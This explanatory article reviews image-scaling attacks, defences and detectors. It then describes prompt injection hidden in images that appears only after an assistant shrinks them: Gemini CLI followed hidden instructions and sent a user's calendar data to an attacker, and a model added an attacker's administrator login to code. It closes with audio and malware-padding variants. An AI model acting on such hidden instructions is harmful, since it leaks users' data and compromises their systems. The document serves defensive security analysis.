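Many programmers never choose a resizing method, so their library's defaults determine how vulnerable their systems are to these attacks. A bilinear kernel of fixed width skips pixels when it shrinks an image by more than a factor of 2. The table describes ordinary colour images.

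| Library | Default method | Skips pixels at large scale factors? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV 5.0 | Bilinear, fixed kernel | Yes |
| TensorFlow (2024) | Bilinear, anti-aliasing off | Yes |
| Keras 3, R interface | Bilinear, anti-aliasing off | Yes |
| Pillow since 7.0 | Bicubic, widened kernel | No |
| torchvision since 0.17 | Bilinear, anti-aliasing on | No |

The OpenCV manual page *Geometric Image Transformations* still lists bilinear interpolation as the default for resizing, although it says that shrunken images generally look best with area averaging. The entry for OpenCV is based on the assumption that its bilinear kernel still has the fixed width that Quiring and colleagues found in version 4.1.

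TensorFlow's mid-2024 manual also gives bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing as the default. An example there shrinks five rows to three, and the middle output row is an exact copy of the third input row. According to the TensorFlow 2.0 documentation, the kernel widens only if the programmer turns on anti-aliasing. R Documentation's *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method* lists the same two defaults for the neural-network library Keras 3.

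Pillow widened its bilinear and bicubic kernels in version 2.7, but its resize function still used nearest neighbour by default, including in version 6.0, which Quiring and colleagues tested. Version 7.0.0 changed the default to bicubic, according to Pillow's release notes, *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* (2020).

As an exception, Pillow still used nearest neighbour for black-and-white images and for palette images, which store each pixel as a position in a list of up to 256 colours. If a program resizes a palette image before converting it to full colour, an attacker can again control the result by changing one pixel per block.

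## Whether repairing the resizing step closes the hole

An image-scaling attack works because the resizing step ignores most of the photograph's pixels. A defender can switch to a kernel that uses every pixel, clean the pixels that the existing kernel uses, shift the sampling positions at random, or try to detect and reject altered photographs. These repairs have different drawbacks, and most of them work less well against an attacker who only wants to hide a small adversarial perturbation.

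### Reading every pixel

Quiring and colleagues describe the ideal resizing method as one that reads every pixel and gives each the same weight, as area averaging does. Suppose an attacker hides a wolf in the sheep photograph for nearest-neighbour resizing at k = 10, changing one pixel in each 100-pixel block by 100 levels. Averaging the block moves the result by only 1 level. If the attacker instead targets a fixed bilinear kernel, they change four pixels in each block and the average moves by 4 levels, so the small picture is 96% sheep and 4% wolf. Anti-aliasing dilutes the hidden picture in much the same way.

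Lohn turned on anti-aliasing in TensorFlow and resized the same 1,000 altered photographs again. Inception V3 now gave the hidden picture's label 0.3% of the time instead of 86.6%, and the cover's label 82.1% of the time instead of 0.2%. Anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about two percentage points, from 86.9% to 85.0% for Inception V3 and from 71.3% to 69.0% for VGG16, which Lohn attributes to blurring. Inception V3's accuracy was a further three points lower on altered photographs, probably because a faint trace of the hidden picture remained after resizing. Anti-aliased resizing can also be orders of magnitude slower for large images.

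Lohn concludes that anti-aliasing eliminates the threat "at least as posed in the current work". The qualification matters because Lohn prepared the files for the default kernel, so the test covers only an attacker who doesn't know about the anti-aliasing.

Quiring and colleagues tested attackers who know about the defence. Against Pillow's widened kernels, they let the attack change two pixels freely in each window and the rest by at most 10 levels, to keep the alterations sparse. On 120 pairs of pictures with scale factors between 4 and 5, the attack never worked for bilinear resizing and worked only once for bicubic, with the hidden picture plainly visible.

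Researchers tried two strategies against area averaging. One spread the change over the whole block, and the other turned as few pixels as possible fully black or white. Even in theory, the second has to turn 44% of a uniform block's pixels white to raise its average from 120 to 180. Both strategies always produced the intended small picture, but they largely overwrote the cover. The average peak signal-to-noise ratios were 8.6 and 6.7 decibels, far below the 25 decibels that indicate a close match. When the attacker could choose the most suitable cover for each hidden picture, the ratios rose to 16 and 12 decibels, but the hidden picture was still visible every time.

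Area averaging stops an attacker from replacing the picture unnoticed, but it does not remove exact collisions, where different images resize to the same output. Cakiroglu and colleagues could still build these at whole-number scale factors.

### Rebuilding the pixels that the kernel reads

A defender who can't change the kernel can clean the photograph first. Quiring and colleagues propose a filter that replaces each pixel the resizing step will read with the median of the pixels around it, leaving out any that the kernel also reads. If resizing shrinks the image by a factor of k in each dimension, the filter takes the median from a window of 2k×2k pixels. With nearest-neighbour resizing at k = 10, the window holds 400 pixels, of which the kernel reads 4. The median comes from the other 396, which an attacker who doesn't know about the filter will have left unchanged. A faster version copies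 a randomly chosen pixel from the window instead.

Both filters stopped every attack that had previously succeeded. Unlike averaging, they also removed nearly all traces of the hidden picture. The median filter restored VGG19's original prediction for the cover in at least 99.6% of altered photographs and preserved the prediction for about 99% of unaltered ones. The random filter did worse, at 88–98% for altered photographs and 89–98% for unaltered ones. The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scale factor, but both filters took much less time than VGG19 needs to classify a picture.

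An attacker who knows about the median filter can defeat it only by changing enough pixels in each window to move the median to the desired value. In tests, attacks failed until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window. Changing even 20% left clear traces, and people noticed the attack in the vast majority of cases. The random filter required even more changes because it picks a pixel from the window at random, so an attacker who changes 40% of the pixels has only a 40% chance of controlling the one it picks.

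### Cropping at random

Cropping shifts the sampling positions, so the kernel may miss the altered pixels. A fixed central crop gives little protection, since an attacker can plan for it. Sitawarin and colleagues found that when images were cropped from 256×256 to 224×224, label-only attacks that didn't account for the crop used perturbations 8–16% larger, mostly because the attacker wasted effort on the discarded border. Attacks that accounted for the crop needed about the same perturbation as with no crop.

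A random crop is harder for an attacker to plan for. Suppose the system cuts a 2,240×2,240 square from a slightly larger photograph, starting zero to nine pixels from the top and from the left, and then shrinks it tenfold with nearest-neighbour resizing. Only one of the 100 possible starting points lines up with the attacker's dots, and with the other 99 the classifier receives the picture of the sheep.

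A random crop still lets the whole hidden picture through 1% of the time. If the system draws a new crop for each upload, an attacker who submits the file 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also enlarge each dot of the hidden picture to a 5×5 square, which raises the chance to 25% per upload but alters a quarter of the photograph. The random filter avoids this weakness by making a separate random choice for each pixel, so the whole hidden picture almost never gets through.

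Cropping to random sizes would also vary the scale factor, which disrupts attacks that depend on one exact output size. But attackers had already defeated random cropping as a defence against ordinary perturbations by averaging over many crops.

### Detecting altered photographs

Preventing an attack doesn't reveal that somebody attempted one. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* points out that the maintainer of a public dataset may need to know which files an attacker has altered. Detection also can't reduce image quality, because it leaves the classifier's input unchanged, an advantage noted in *Decamouflage* (2020), which presents a set of detection methods. But the system then needs a way to handle rejected images.

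One way to detect an altered image is to shrink it, enlarge it again and compare the result with the input. An ordinary photograph loses only fine detail, but the altered picture of a sheep comes back as a wolf. Another way is to look for the regular spacing of the altered pixels. If an attacker changes every tenth pixel of a 2,240-pixel row, the Fourier transform has peaks at multiples of 224 cycles per row, and the defender can calculate these positions in advance.

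In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared such methods on 585 altered and 585 unaltered photographs for each resizing method. They used half of the photographs to set each detector's threshold, aiming for 1% false alarms, and the other half to test it. Guessing would score 50%. The hidden content was a complete picture, a complete picture blended in at 30% strength, or a black square covering 225 of the small image's 50,176 pixels.

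| Detection method | Complete picture | Faint picture | Small square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of Fourier peaks from the expected positions | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Strength of the Fourier spectrum at those positions | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Re-enlarged copy, comparing brightness histograms | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Re-enlarged copy, comparing pixel by pixel | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |

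Comparing a picture with its re-enlarged copy is a good test for a replaced picture but useless for a small hidden square, because nearly all of the picture still matches. An earlier Fourier method from *Decamouflage*, which counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, scored 50% even on complete pictures. Ordinary photographs can have peaks too, for example from a car's radiator grille.

The ranking reversed when the methods were tested against attackers who knew about the defences. These attackers added decoy peaks to the spectrum, which reduced the peak-distance method's accuracy to 62% on complete pictures, while 99% of the hidden pictures still worked. The photographs lost some brightness and contrast but remained recognisable. For small squares, the method's accuracy fell to 33%.

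The pixel-by-pixel comparison is harder to evade. Quiring, Müller and Rieck argued from the libraries' enlarging code, without attacking the comparison themselves, that an attacker can't hide the wolf again when the software enlarges it. The way the comparison works also supports this, because a photograph that passes must closely match the enlarged wolf, and a person would then see the wolf too. A histogram comparison doesn't ensure this because it ignores where the pixels are. The researchers recommend combining Fourier and pixel-based methods.

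Some pictures change meaning when shrunk, even if the resizing skips no pixels. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to work text into textured scenes such as foliage. Vision-language models often failed to read the text at 512×512 but could read it after Lanczos resizing to 64×64. General-purpose input transformations barely helped. A detector that checks for consistency across scales lowered the attack's success from 61% to 24%. When the attackers had one round to adapt to the detector, it lowered success from 43% to 15%. It rejected none of the matched clean pictures. The effect depends on extreme shrinking. In the main tests, success averaged 59% at 64×64 and 7% at 224×224.

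### Attacking the resizer and the classifier together

An attacker can change the label with a small adversarial perturbation instead of replacing the whole picture, and a weak resizing step can make that perturbation easier to hide. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) built attacks that exploit weaknesses in both the classifier and the resizing step, using only the labels the system returns.

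Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump add random noise to a picture and use the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads to a wrong answer. On a full-size photograph, most of that noise falls on pixels that a fixed kernel ignores. Scaling-aware noise sampling instead draws the noise u at the size of the small picture, then looks for full-size noise U that produces u after resizing. Solving this exactly for every sample would be slow, so the attack takes a single gradient of

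‖D(x + U) − (Dx + u)‖₂².

At U = 0, the gradient is −2Dᵀu. Multiplying by Dᵀ places the noise only on pixels the kernel uses, in proportion to their weights. The minus sign makes no difference because the noise is random.

The main test used 672×672 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 224×224 with OpenCV's bilinear method for a ResNet-50. The next table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation, divided by the scale factor so that pictures of different sizes can be compared. The figure in brackets is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded with a perturbation of at most 1.0.

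| HopSkipJump attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| On the small picture | 1.78 (33%) | 0.94 (53%) |
| On the photograph, ordinary noise | 1.42 (36%) | 0.82 (60%) |
| On the photograph, scaling-aware noise | 0.45 (74%) | 0.28 (90%) |

With 10,000 queries, the scaling-aware attack needed less than half the perturbation that the attack on the small picture needed with 20,000.

Dividing by the scale factor accounts for most of this advantage. In a test on photographs of faces with 10,000 queries, the median ℓ2 change after this division was 5.26 for the small picture, 1.73 at k = 3 and 1.03 at k = 5. Multiplying the last two figures by 3 and 5 gives about 5.2, so the attacker needed almost the same ℓ2 change at every size, although a larger photograph has more pixels in which to hide that change. This similarity is expected because OpenCV's bilinear method copies single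 pixels at odd whole-number factors, so factors of 3 and 5 favour the attacker.

The weakness also affected Tencent's commercial image-analysis service. Gao and colleagues attacked it with 3,000 queries per picture, at a cost of $1.18 each. Exploiting the resizing step raised their success rate from 22% to 52% at a perturbation limit of 2.0.

They then tested five defences against image-scaling attacks: the median filter, the random filter and three detectors from *Decamouflage*. Only the random filter removed the attacker's advantage.

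The median filter fails because an attacker needs to shift the median only slightly, and small pixel changes can do that. For example, a window with the values 100, 104, 108, 110, 112, 116 and 120 has a median of 110. An attacker can raise the median to 112 by raising the middle pixel by 2 levels, whereas raising it to 200 would require changing four of the seven pixels by at least 80 levels each.

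The filter still hinders an ordinary search, because once another pixel becomes the median, changing the first one further has no effect. With the filter, the attack needed a median perturbation of 6.01 after 10,000 queries. Gao and colleagues used the real median when querying the system but a weighted average of the middle values when computing gradients. This reduced the figure to 1.24, still below the 1.78 for the small picture.

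The detectors failed because small perturbations barely change the re-enlarged copy and don't produce the Fourier peaks that a hidden picture does. The newer detectors might do better, but Quiring, Müller and Rieck didn't test them against this combined attack.

The random filter works because, averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in the window the same weight. Filtering and resizing together amount to area averaging, so no small group of pixels determines the result. But the filter changes the classifier's answer for up to about a tenth of unaltered photographs.

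### What an attacker gains from knowing the preprocessing

Sitawarin and colleagues extended this kind of attack to other preprocessing steps. Their method preprocesses each noisy test picture before submitting it. For steps such as rounding, preprocessing the picture again changes nothing, so the attacker knows exactly which noise reaches the classifier. The attack then passes the estimated gradient back through the preprocessing step to find the matching change to the original picture.

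The following table gives the average ℓ2 change that QEBA, another label-only attack, needed to produce a chosen wrong label. Without preprocessing, the average was 19.1.

| Preprocessing | Unaware | Scaling-aware noise | Sitawarin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central crop, 256 to 224 | 22.2 | 31.5 | 19.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 90.5 | 32.2 | 19.4 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 56.4 | 57.2 | 28.8 |
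| Resizing to 256, crop to 224, 8-bit rounding | 122.4 | 144.9 | 97.9 |
| Resizing to 256, crop to 224, JPEG at quality 60 | 283.1 | 237.5 | 153.7 |

An attacker who knows the preprocessing can overcome almost all of the apparent protection from a single crop or resizing step. This knowledge helps the attacker less when a system combines several steps, but it still reduced the size of the perturbation needed by 20% for one combination and 46% for the other.

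Attackers gained more from knowing the preprocessing than from choosing the best attack. When any wrong label counted as success, the weakest attack that accounted for nearest-neighbour resizing needed a change of 5.8, while the strongest attack that did not needed 16.5.

A wider kernel doesn't stop an attacker from learning how the system resizes images, because the null-space test works for every kernel used to shrink an image.

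### What a repaired resizer leaves open

A weak resizing kernel lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change to the image, and a better kernel does remove that advantage. With area averaging, the required ℓ2 change, divided by the scale factor, is the same as for attacking the classifier directly.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this with PGD, giving the attacker full access to the system. They tested OpenCV's area averaging and Pillow's bilinear filter in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With both, attacking the full-size photograph was no more effective than attacking the resized one. They recommend such resizing methods over added filters, but note that changing the method in a deployed system may mean replacing libraries, losing some accuracy or retraining the model.

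Repairing the resizer stops an attacker from making a photograph of a sheep reach the classifier as a picture of a wolf, but a small perturbation can still make the classifier label the sheep as a wolf. Even with adversarial training, this network's accuracy fell from 58% to 35% when an attacker could make an ℓ2 change of 3 to the small picture.

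## Hidden instructions that appear when an AI assistant shrinks an image

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a picture. The assistant receives this material along with the user's request and may follow the attacker's instructions as though the user had written them.

An AI assistant's software may shrink an image before the model processes it. An image-scaling attack can hide a written instruction that appears only in the smaller version, so a user looking at the full-size picture does not see it. The same technique can hide a wolf in a photograph of a sheep. The consequences can be more serious than a classifier's wrong label, because an assistant with access to email, calendars or files can act on the instruction.

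### Attacks on Google products and Genspark

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, reports that the attack worked on six commercial products. Five gave access to Google's models: the command-line assistant Gemini CLI, the developer workspace Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website, its programming interface, and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The sixth was Genspark, an assistant from another company. Many newer models no longer require images of one fixed size, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads.

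The researchers first inferred each product's resizing method from the distortions it produced in test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

In the most serious demonstration, researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets programs operate other applications. The user gave the assistant an ordinary-looking picture that showed instructions when shrunk. The assistant followed them without asking for confirmation and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The user saw no preview of the shrunken picture.

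Vertex AI Studio did display the picture, but at full size, so a user who checked the screen would have seen nothing wrong.

Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the attack worked, so its demonstrations show that the attack was possible on these products in 2025, but not how reliable it was.

### Automatic approval and Google's response

Gemini CLI uses outside tools through programs called MCP servers, which follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Each server has a "trust" setting that, when on, lets the assistant use all of that server's tools without asking the user. Trail of Bits used what it describes as the default configuration for Zapier's server, which turned this setting on.

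According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary for investors, Google did not consider this a vulnerability in its product's default configuration because the user has to override safety settings first. The current Gemini CLI documentation is consistent with this account. The "trust" setting is off by default, and the documentation advises turning it on "only for servers you completely control", which would exclude Zapier's for most people.

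Both accounts can be correct, since a user who copied Zapier's configuration would have switched off Google's safeguard, perhaps without realising it. But Google's answer addresses only the theft of the calendar data. Vertex AI Studio also showed users a different picture from the one the model read, and it doesn't use Gemini CLI's "trust" setting.

Gemini CLI now limits tools in several ways. When it asks for confirmation, the user can allow the action once, always allow that tool, always allow that server, or cancel. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, the program doesn't connect to MCP servers in a folder the user hasn't marked as trusted. These safeguards restrict what the assistant can do, but they don't change how it resizes or displays pictures. A user who chooses to always allow Zapier's server recreates the conditions of the demonstration.

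### Measuring how often the attack works

In *Chameleon* (December 2025), Zeeshan and Saud Satti tried to measure how often an attack of this kind succeeds against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their program makes small changes to a large picture, submits it, scores the model's reply and adjusts the picture, for up to 50 rounds. The score rewards a successful injection and penalises visible changes. According to the abstract, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt to the model's replies.

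The rest of the paper does not support these figures well. Its results section instead reports success rates of 87% and 91% for two search methods, with 100 trials each on a set of only 20 pictures, and includes no test of fixed attacks. No experiment matches the abstract's claim that the attack reduced accuracy in multi-step tasks by more than 45%. One search method reportedly averaged 23 rounds but only 12 calls to the model, although the procedure described in the paper calls the model in every round.

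It is also unclear what the attack achieved. The paper gives identical percentages for successful injections and "unintended" replies, so a trial may have counted as a success even if the model read no hidden instruction. The paper also reports no comparison with the same pictures sent without resizing. Success rates were similar for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing (86–92%), which Zeeshan and Satti take as evidence that the attack works across resizing methods. But image-scaling attacks usually depend on the exact method, so the similar rates could also mean that resizing had little to do with the effect.

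The changes may also have been visible. The paper calls them imperceptible but reports no test with human viewers. Its reported average distances correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 22 and 18 brightness levels, or peak signal-to-noise ratios of 21 and 23 decibels, below the 25 decibels that Quiring and colleagues required for a strong match.

Zhao and colleagues more carefully tested their attack, which hides text in generated textured scenes. They paired 30 instructions with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 test cases, and finished all the pictures before showing any to the four models. Each model received each picture at 512×512 and as a smaller copy, and was asked to describe the image and report any text. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each reply contained the hidden instruction, without seeing the picture. An attack counted as successful only if the instruction appeared in the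 model's reply to the smaller copy but not in its reply to the 512×512 picture.

The table gives the success rates. The first column of results is for QR-Monster, an existing tool for working patterns into generated scenes.

| Model | QR-Monster, 64×64 | New method, 64×64 | New method, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.3% | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.7% | 62.7% | 17.7% |
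| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.0% | 54.3% | 7.0% |

The attack works best when the software discards more than 98% of the pixels. At 336×336, a more realistic size for a vision-language model, average success was 5.6%. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64×64 condition as a stress test and don't assume that deployed models shrink pictures that much.

The rates also depend on the judge. In a separate test of defences on 70 pictures, the main judge counted 61% of undefended attacks as successful, while a stricter judge that required an exact match counted 16%. The researchers don't claim that people would miss the text that the model misses at 512×512, so a user might notice it at full size.

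The main test measured only whether models could read the hidden instructions. To test whether models obeyed them, Zhao and colleagues placed the pictures on web pages used by two AI agents. Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases, compared with 37% for the baseline, but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3%. GPT-4o reported it in 30% of cases, compared with 13% for the baseline, and acted in 3.7%, compared with 1.7%. With 300 cases, that is five or six more harmful actions per agent, which could be due to chance.

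Neither study tested the newest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released successors to the models in the table by November 2026, when Zhao and colleagues' study appeared. *Chameleon* tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than the Gemini-3-Flash in the table.

### Resampling sound

Voice assistants could have a similar weakness, because software often reduces the sampling rate of a recording before a speech recogniser processes it. Suppose a recording has 48,000 samples per second and the recogniser needs 16,000. If the software keeps every third sample and discards the rest, a 17 kHz tone, which many adults can't hear, becomes identical to a 1 kHz tone, which lies in the range of speech. A well-designed resampler prevents this by first removing everything above 8 kHz, the equivalent of anti-aliasing for images.

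The abstract of the 2025 Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* lists audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, among the steps an attacker could use for prompt injection. It names only the Google services and Genspark as targets, both in connection with images, and gives no success rates for audio. An attacker using audio would need to know how the system resamples sound. *ALIF*, which studied a different kind of attack on speech recognition, calls such knowledge "a strong assumption", but the image researchers worked out the resizing method from test patterns.

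Researchers had already shown that voice assistants can receive commands people can't hear. *DolphinAttack* (2017) shifted spoken commands to frequencies above 20 kHz and tested them on systems including Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa. The commands made Siri start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode through Google Now, and changed the navigation system in an Audi. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, the microphone aliases such ultrasonic commands to below 20 kHz when it records them.

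*DolphinAttack* relied on a different mechanism, distortion in the microphone circuit. The circuit doesn't respond in exact proportion to the sound it receives, and this recreates the original speech at audible frequencies. Since this happens before the sound is digitised, a better resampler wouldn't remove the command.

### Weighing the advice

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit upload size instead of shrinking images, show users the image the model receives, and require explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

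Limiting the size of uploads removes the resizing step that the attack depends on, but the limit has to match what the model accepts. Otherwise, a later part of the system may still shrink the image. The limit also inconveniences users, who would have to shrink a typical phone photograph before uploading it.

Trail of Bits advises developers who keep resizing not to rely on a better kernel for protection. In tests by Quiring and colleagues, anti-aliasing and area averaging prevented attackers from replacing a whole picture unnoticed. However, these methods don't remove text made of large shapes. When Zhao and colleagues shrank 100 of their pictures, the attack succeeded on 68% without a defence and on 67% with area averaging.

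Limiting image size also doesn't stop instructions that are hard to see at full size. Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, blended text into the background of ordinary photographs, with a success rate of up to 64% on GPT-4-turbo, an older model. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all susceptible when the security company DeepKeep used near-invisible text, such as white on white. The article gives no success rates, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the finding.

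A preview of the resized picture lets a user spot a message that appears only after shrinking. It would have helped in Vertex AI Studio, where the interface didn't show the resized version. It would also have helped in command-line tools, where the victim may not see the rescaled image at all, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*. But the user has to look at the preview carefully, and white text on a white background would be just as hard to see there. An agent that collects pictures from websites may also process many of them with nobody watching.

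*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes a defence in which a separate model extracts the text from a picture, and a notice tells the assistant not to follow any instruction that appears only in the image. If the extraction uses the full-size picture, it should miss text that appears only after shrinking, so the notice would cover that text. The paper also lists shrinking a picture and then enlarging it as a defence, because this blurs ordinary written text, but in an image-scaling attack the shrinking could reveal the hidden text.

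A notice protects the user only if the model follows it. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes of prompt injection in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." If developers can't prevent a model from following hidden instructions, they need to limit the consequences.

Confirmation can protect the user even when a hidden instruction fools the model, because the check is outside the model. In Gemini CLI, ordinary program code decides whether to ask the user before the assistant uses a tool, and text in a picture can't make that code skip the question. With the "trust" setting off, the model could still have received the hidden instruction and tried to send the calendar data, but the program would have asked the user first. A user who had only uploaded a picture would have had good reason to refuse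 a request to send an email. This protection works the same way whether the instruction came from a resized image, white text or a web page.

Asking the user for confirmation is less useful when the harmful action looks like part of the task. In one of DeepKeep's tests, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website, and instructions hidden in an image made the model add a login system with administrator access for the attacker. The developer expected the assistant to write code, so a request for permission to write it would not have seemed suspicious. Confirmation also doesn't stop hidden instructions from producing a false answer, because the assistant can answer without using a tool.

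Developers can also remove dangerous actions. The Black Hat abstract recommends the action-selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed set of permitted actions. Users of Gemini CLI can similarly exclude individual tools, and the Gemini CLI documentation gives the example of blocking the one that sends Gmail messages. An assistant with no tool for sending data out could still read a hidden instruction to email the user's calendar to an attacker, but it couldn't carry out the instruction.

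## Malware files shrunk into small images

Many malware classifiers turn programs into images and then shrink them. An attacker who can make a program as large as they like can exploit this through dilution, which means adding so much useless data that the important part almost disappears when the classifier shrinks the image. The program still runs with the useless data attached, whereas the same treatment would ruin a photograph. Dilution is a third way to exploit resizing, and it works without the pixel-skipping kernel that image-scaling attacks need or the cancelling patterns that exact collisions need.

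### Turning a program into an image

A byteplot is a greyscale image in which each pixel is one byte of a file. A byte holds a number from 0 to 255, with 0 shown as black and 255 as white. The bytes fill the image row by row, from left to right, at a chosen width. *Malware Images*, a set of slides by Nataraj on the method, lists widths from 32 pixels for files under 10 kB to 1,024 pixels for files over 1,000 kB. Code, text, data and blocks of zeros all have different textures in the image.

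Malware authors often change small parts of an existing program to produce a new variant, so programs from the same family tend to have similar byteplots. Knowing the family helps an analyst predict what a program will do. In an early test on 2,000 files from eight families, Nataraj's classifier identified the right family 98% of the time by comparing image textures, without running the programs or decoding their instructions.

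Most later classifiers use neural networks that accept images of only one size. A full-size byteplot could also take up too much memory, since a 4 MiB file becomes an image of 2,048×2,048 pixels. Researchers therefore usually shrink byteplots to about 224×224. *ViPER* (2026), a malware detector, uses bilinear resizing. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of ten datasets, also resizes every image to 224×224. It notes that this discards the file's size and rescales the texture by a different factor for each file.

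### What padding leaves of a program

Suppose a program of 1.19 MB becomes a square byteplot of 1,091×1,091 pixels. Shrinking it to 224×224 reduces each side by a factor of 4.9, so each pixel of the small image stands for about 24 bytes.

The attacker now adds bytes to the end of the file until it reaches 100 MB, which makes a byteplot of 10,000×10,000 pixels. Each row holds 10,000 bytes, so the program fills the top 119 rows, or 1.2% of the image. After resizing, it covers 2.7 of the 224 rows. That is about 600 pixels, each representing roughly 2,000 bytes of the program.

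Anti-aliasing doesn't solve this problem. If the program's bytes were random, they would have a standard deviation of 74 brightness levels. Averages of 24 bytes would vary by about 15 levels, but averages of 2,000 bytes would vary by less than 2, leaving an almost even grey. A fixed bilinear kernel keeps more contrast, but it reads only about 2,700 of the program's 1.19 million bytes and skips the first 21 rows of the padded image. A program under 210 kB would fit within those rows, so all such programs padded with zeros would shrink to the same black square.

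Padding also changes the texture. When rows grow from 1,091 to 10,000 bytes, different bytes end up above and below each other, so vertical patterns change even before the software shrinks the image.

### Testing padded malware

Peters and Farhat (2023), in *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning*, call this adversarial enlargement. They first measured the effect of ordinary resizing on one unpadded file, the 1,091×1,091 byteplot in the example above. After they shrank it to 224×224 and enlarged it again, each restored pixel revealed 0.913 bits out of 6.26, or 14.6%, about the original byte in the same place. When they added black pixels before resizing, the figure for the program's part of the image fell further.

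The 14.6% measures how well the byte values survive, but classification depends more on whether the differences between families survive. The same researchers' main experiment confirms that a network can still recognise a file's family when most of its byte values are lost.

For that experiment, the researchers used Microsoft's Malware Classification dataset, which has 10,860 files from nine families. They kept 1,000 files for testing. Their baseline network shrank square byteplots to 224×224 with bilinear resizing. They then enlarged every test file to 10,000×10,000 pixels by appending either zeros or random noise. The table also includes two versions of their alternative, which reads the file in patches at full resolution.

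| Network | Ordinary files | Padded with zeros | Padded with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing to 224×224 | 96.3% | 22.8% | 4.3% |
| Full-resolution patches | 97.3% | 94.0% | 84.5% |
| Full-resolution patches, gated version | 95.0% | 96.6% | 82.7% |

The resizing network classified every file padded with zeros as Lollipop, one of the malware families. Lollipop makes up about 23% of the malware in the dataset, according to the counts in *COPYCAT* (Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2019). The network was therefore no more accurate on the padded files than a program that always answers "Lollipop".

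### Reading the file at full resolution

Peters and Farhat's alternative keeps the byteplot at full size. It draws the file 224 pixels wide and cuts it into 224×224 patches, each with 50,176 consecutive bytes. A network summarises each patch as 512 numbers, and a smaller network gives each patch an attention weight based on its apparent importance. The model keeps the 12 patches with the highest weights and uses a weighted average of their summaries to predict the malware family. The gated version adds a step designed to suppress irrelevant patches.

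Keeping only 12 patches was essential. The first version averaged all the patches and scored just 3–5% in testing. A 100 MB file has 1,993 patches, and the program in the example fills only 24 of them. Each patch of noise padding received a weight of about 0.0003, but in some files these weights added up to more than 80% of the total, so the padding again diluted the program, this time during averaging.

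Because the model averages only 12 patches, an attacker who knows this could try to add 12 that draw more attention than any of the program's own. If that worked, about 600 kB of added data would exclude the program from the average. Peters and Farhat tested only padding made of zeros and noise, and they expect the model to struggle with files padded with harmless programs or malware from other families.

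Working at full resolution also takes more time. The patch model took about 5 milliseconds to process an ordinary file and 300 to 380 milliseconds for a padded one, so an attacker could pad files just to slow a scanner down.

In 2019, Ke He and D.-S. Kim tried to avoid resizing with spatial pyramid pooling, which divides an image of any size into a fixed number of regions and summarises each one, so the output always has the same length. *Malware Detection with Malware Images using Deep Learning Techniques* reports that a simple version needed too much memory to be practical. According to Peters and Farhat, He and Kim then classified patches separately and called a file malicious if any patch looked malicious. This failed badly, which He and Kim attributed to malware features that crossed patch boundaries and to training the network on whole images but testing it on patches. The patch model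 avoids the boundary problem in part by combining its summaries of the patches before classifying the file.

*Multi scale learning based malware variant detection* reports 99% accuracy with the same kind of pooling, so the method can work on ordinary files. That result doesn't show how well it works on padded files.

### Lost information or unfamiliar images

Peters and Farhat conclude that the resizing network failed because resizing destroyed the information it needed. But a network can also fail because an image looks nothing like its training data, even if the image still contains enough information to identify the malware family.

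So it matters whether the resizing network had trained on padded files, but the paper is unclear about this. According to the description of the set-up, every model trained only on unmodified files, but the results section refers to training on enlarged files and lists separate training times for them. Those times suggest that the first account is correct. The patch model needed 186 milliseconds to classify one padded file, so 20 passes through about 9,800 padded training files would have taken at least ten hours, but the longest run took less than four and a half hours. The resizing network had therefore probably never trained on an image that was almost entirely black or filled with noise.

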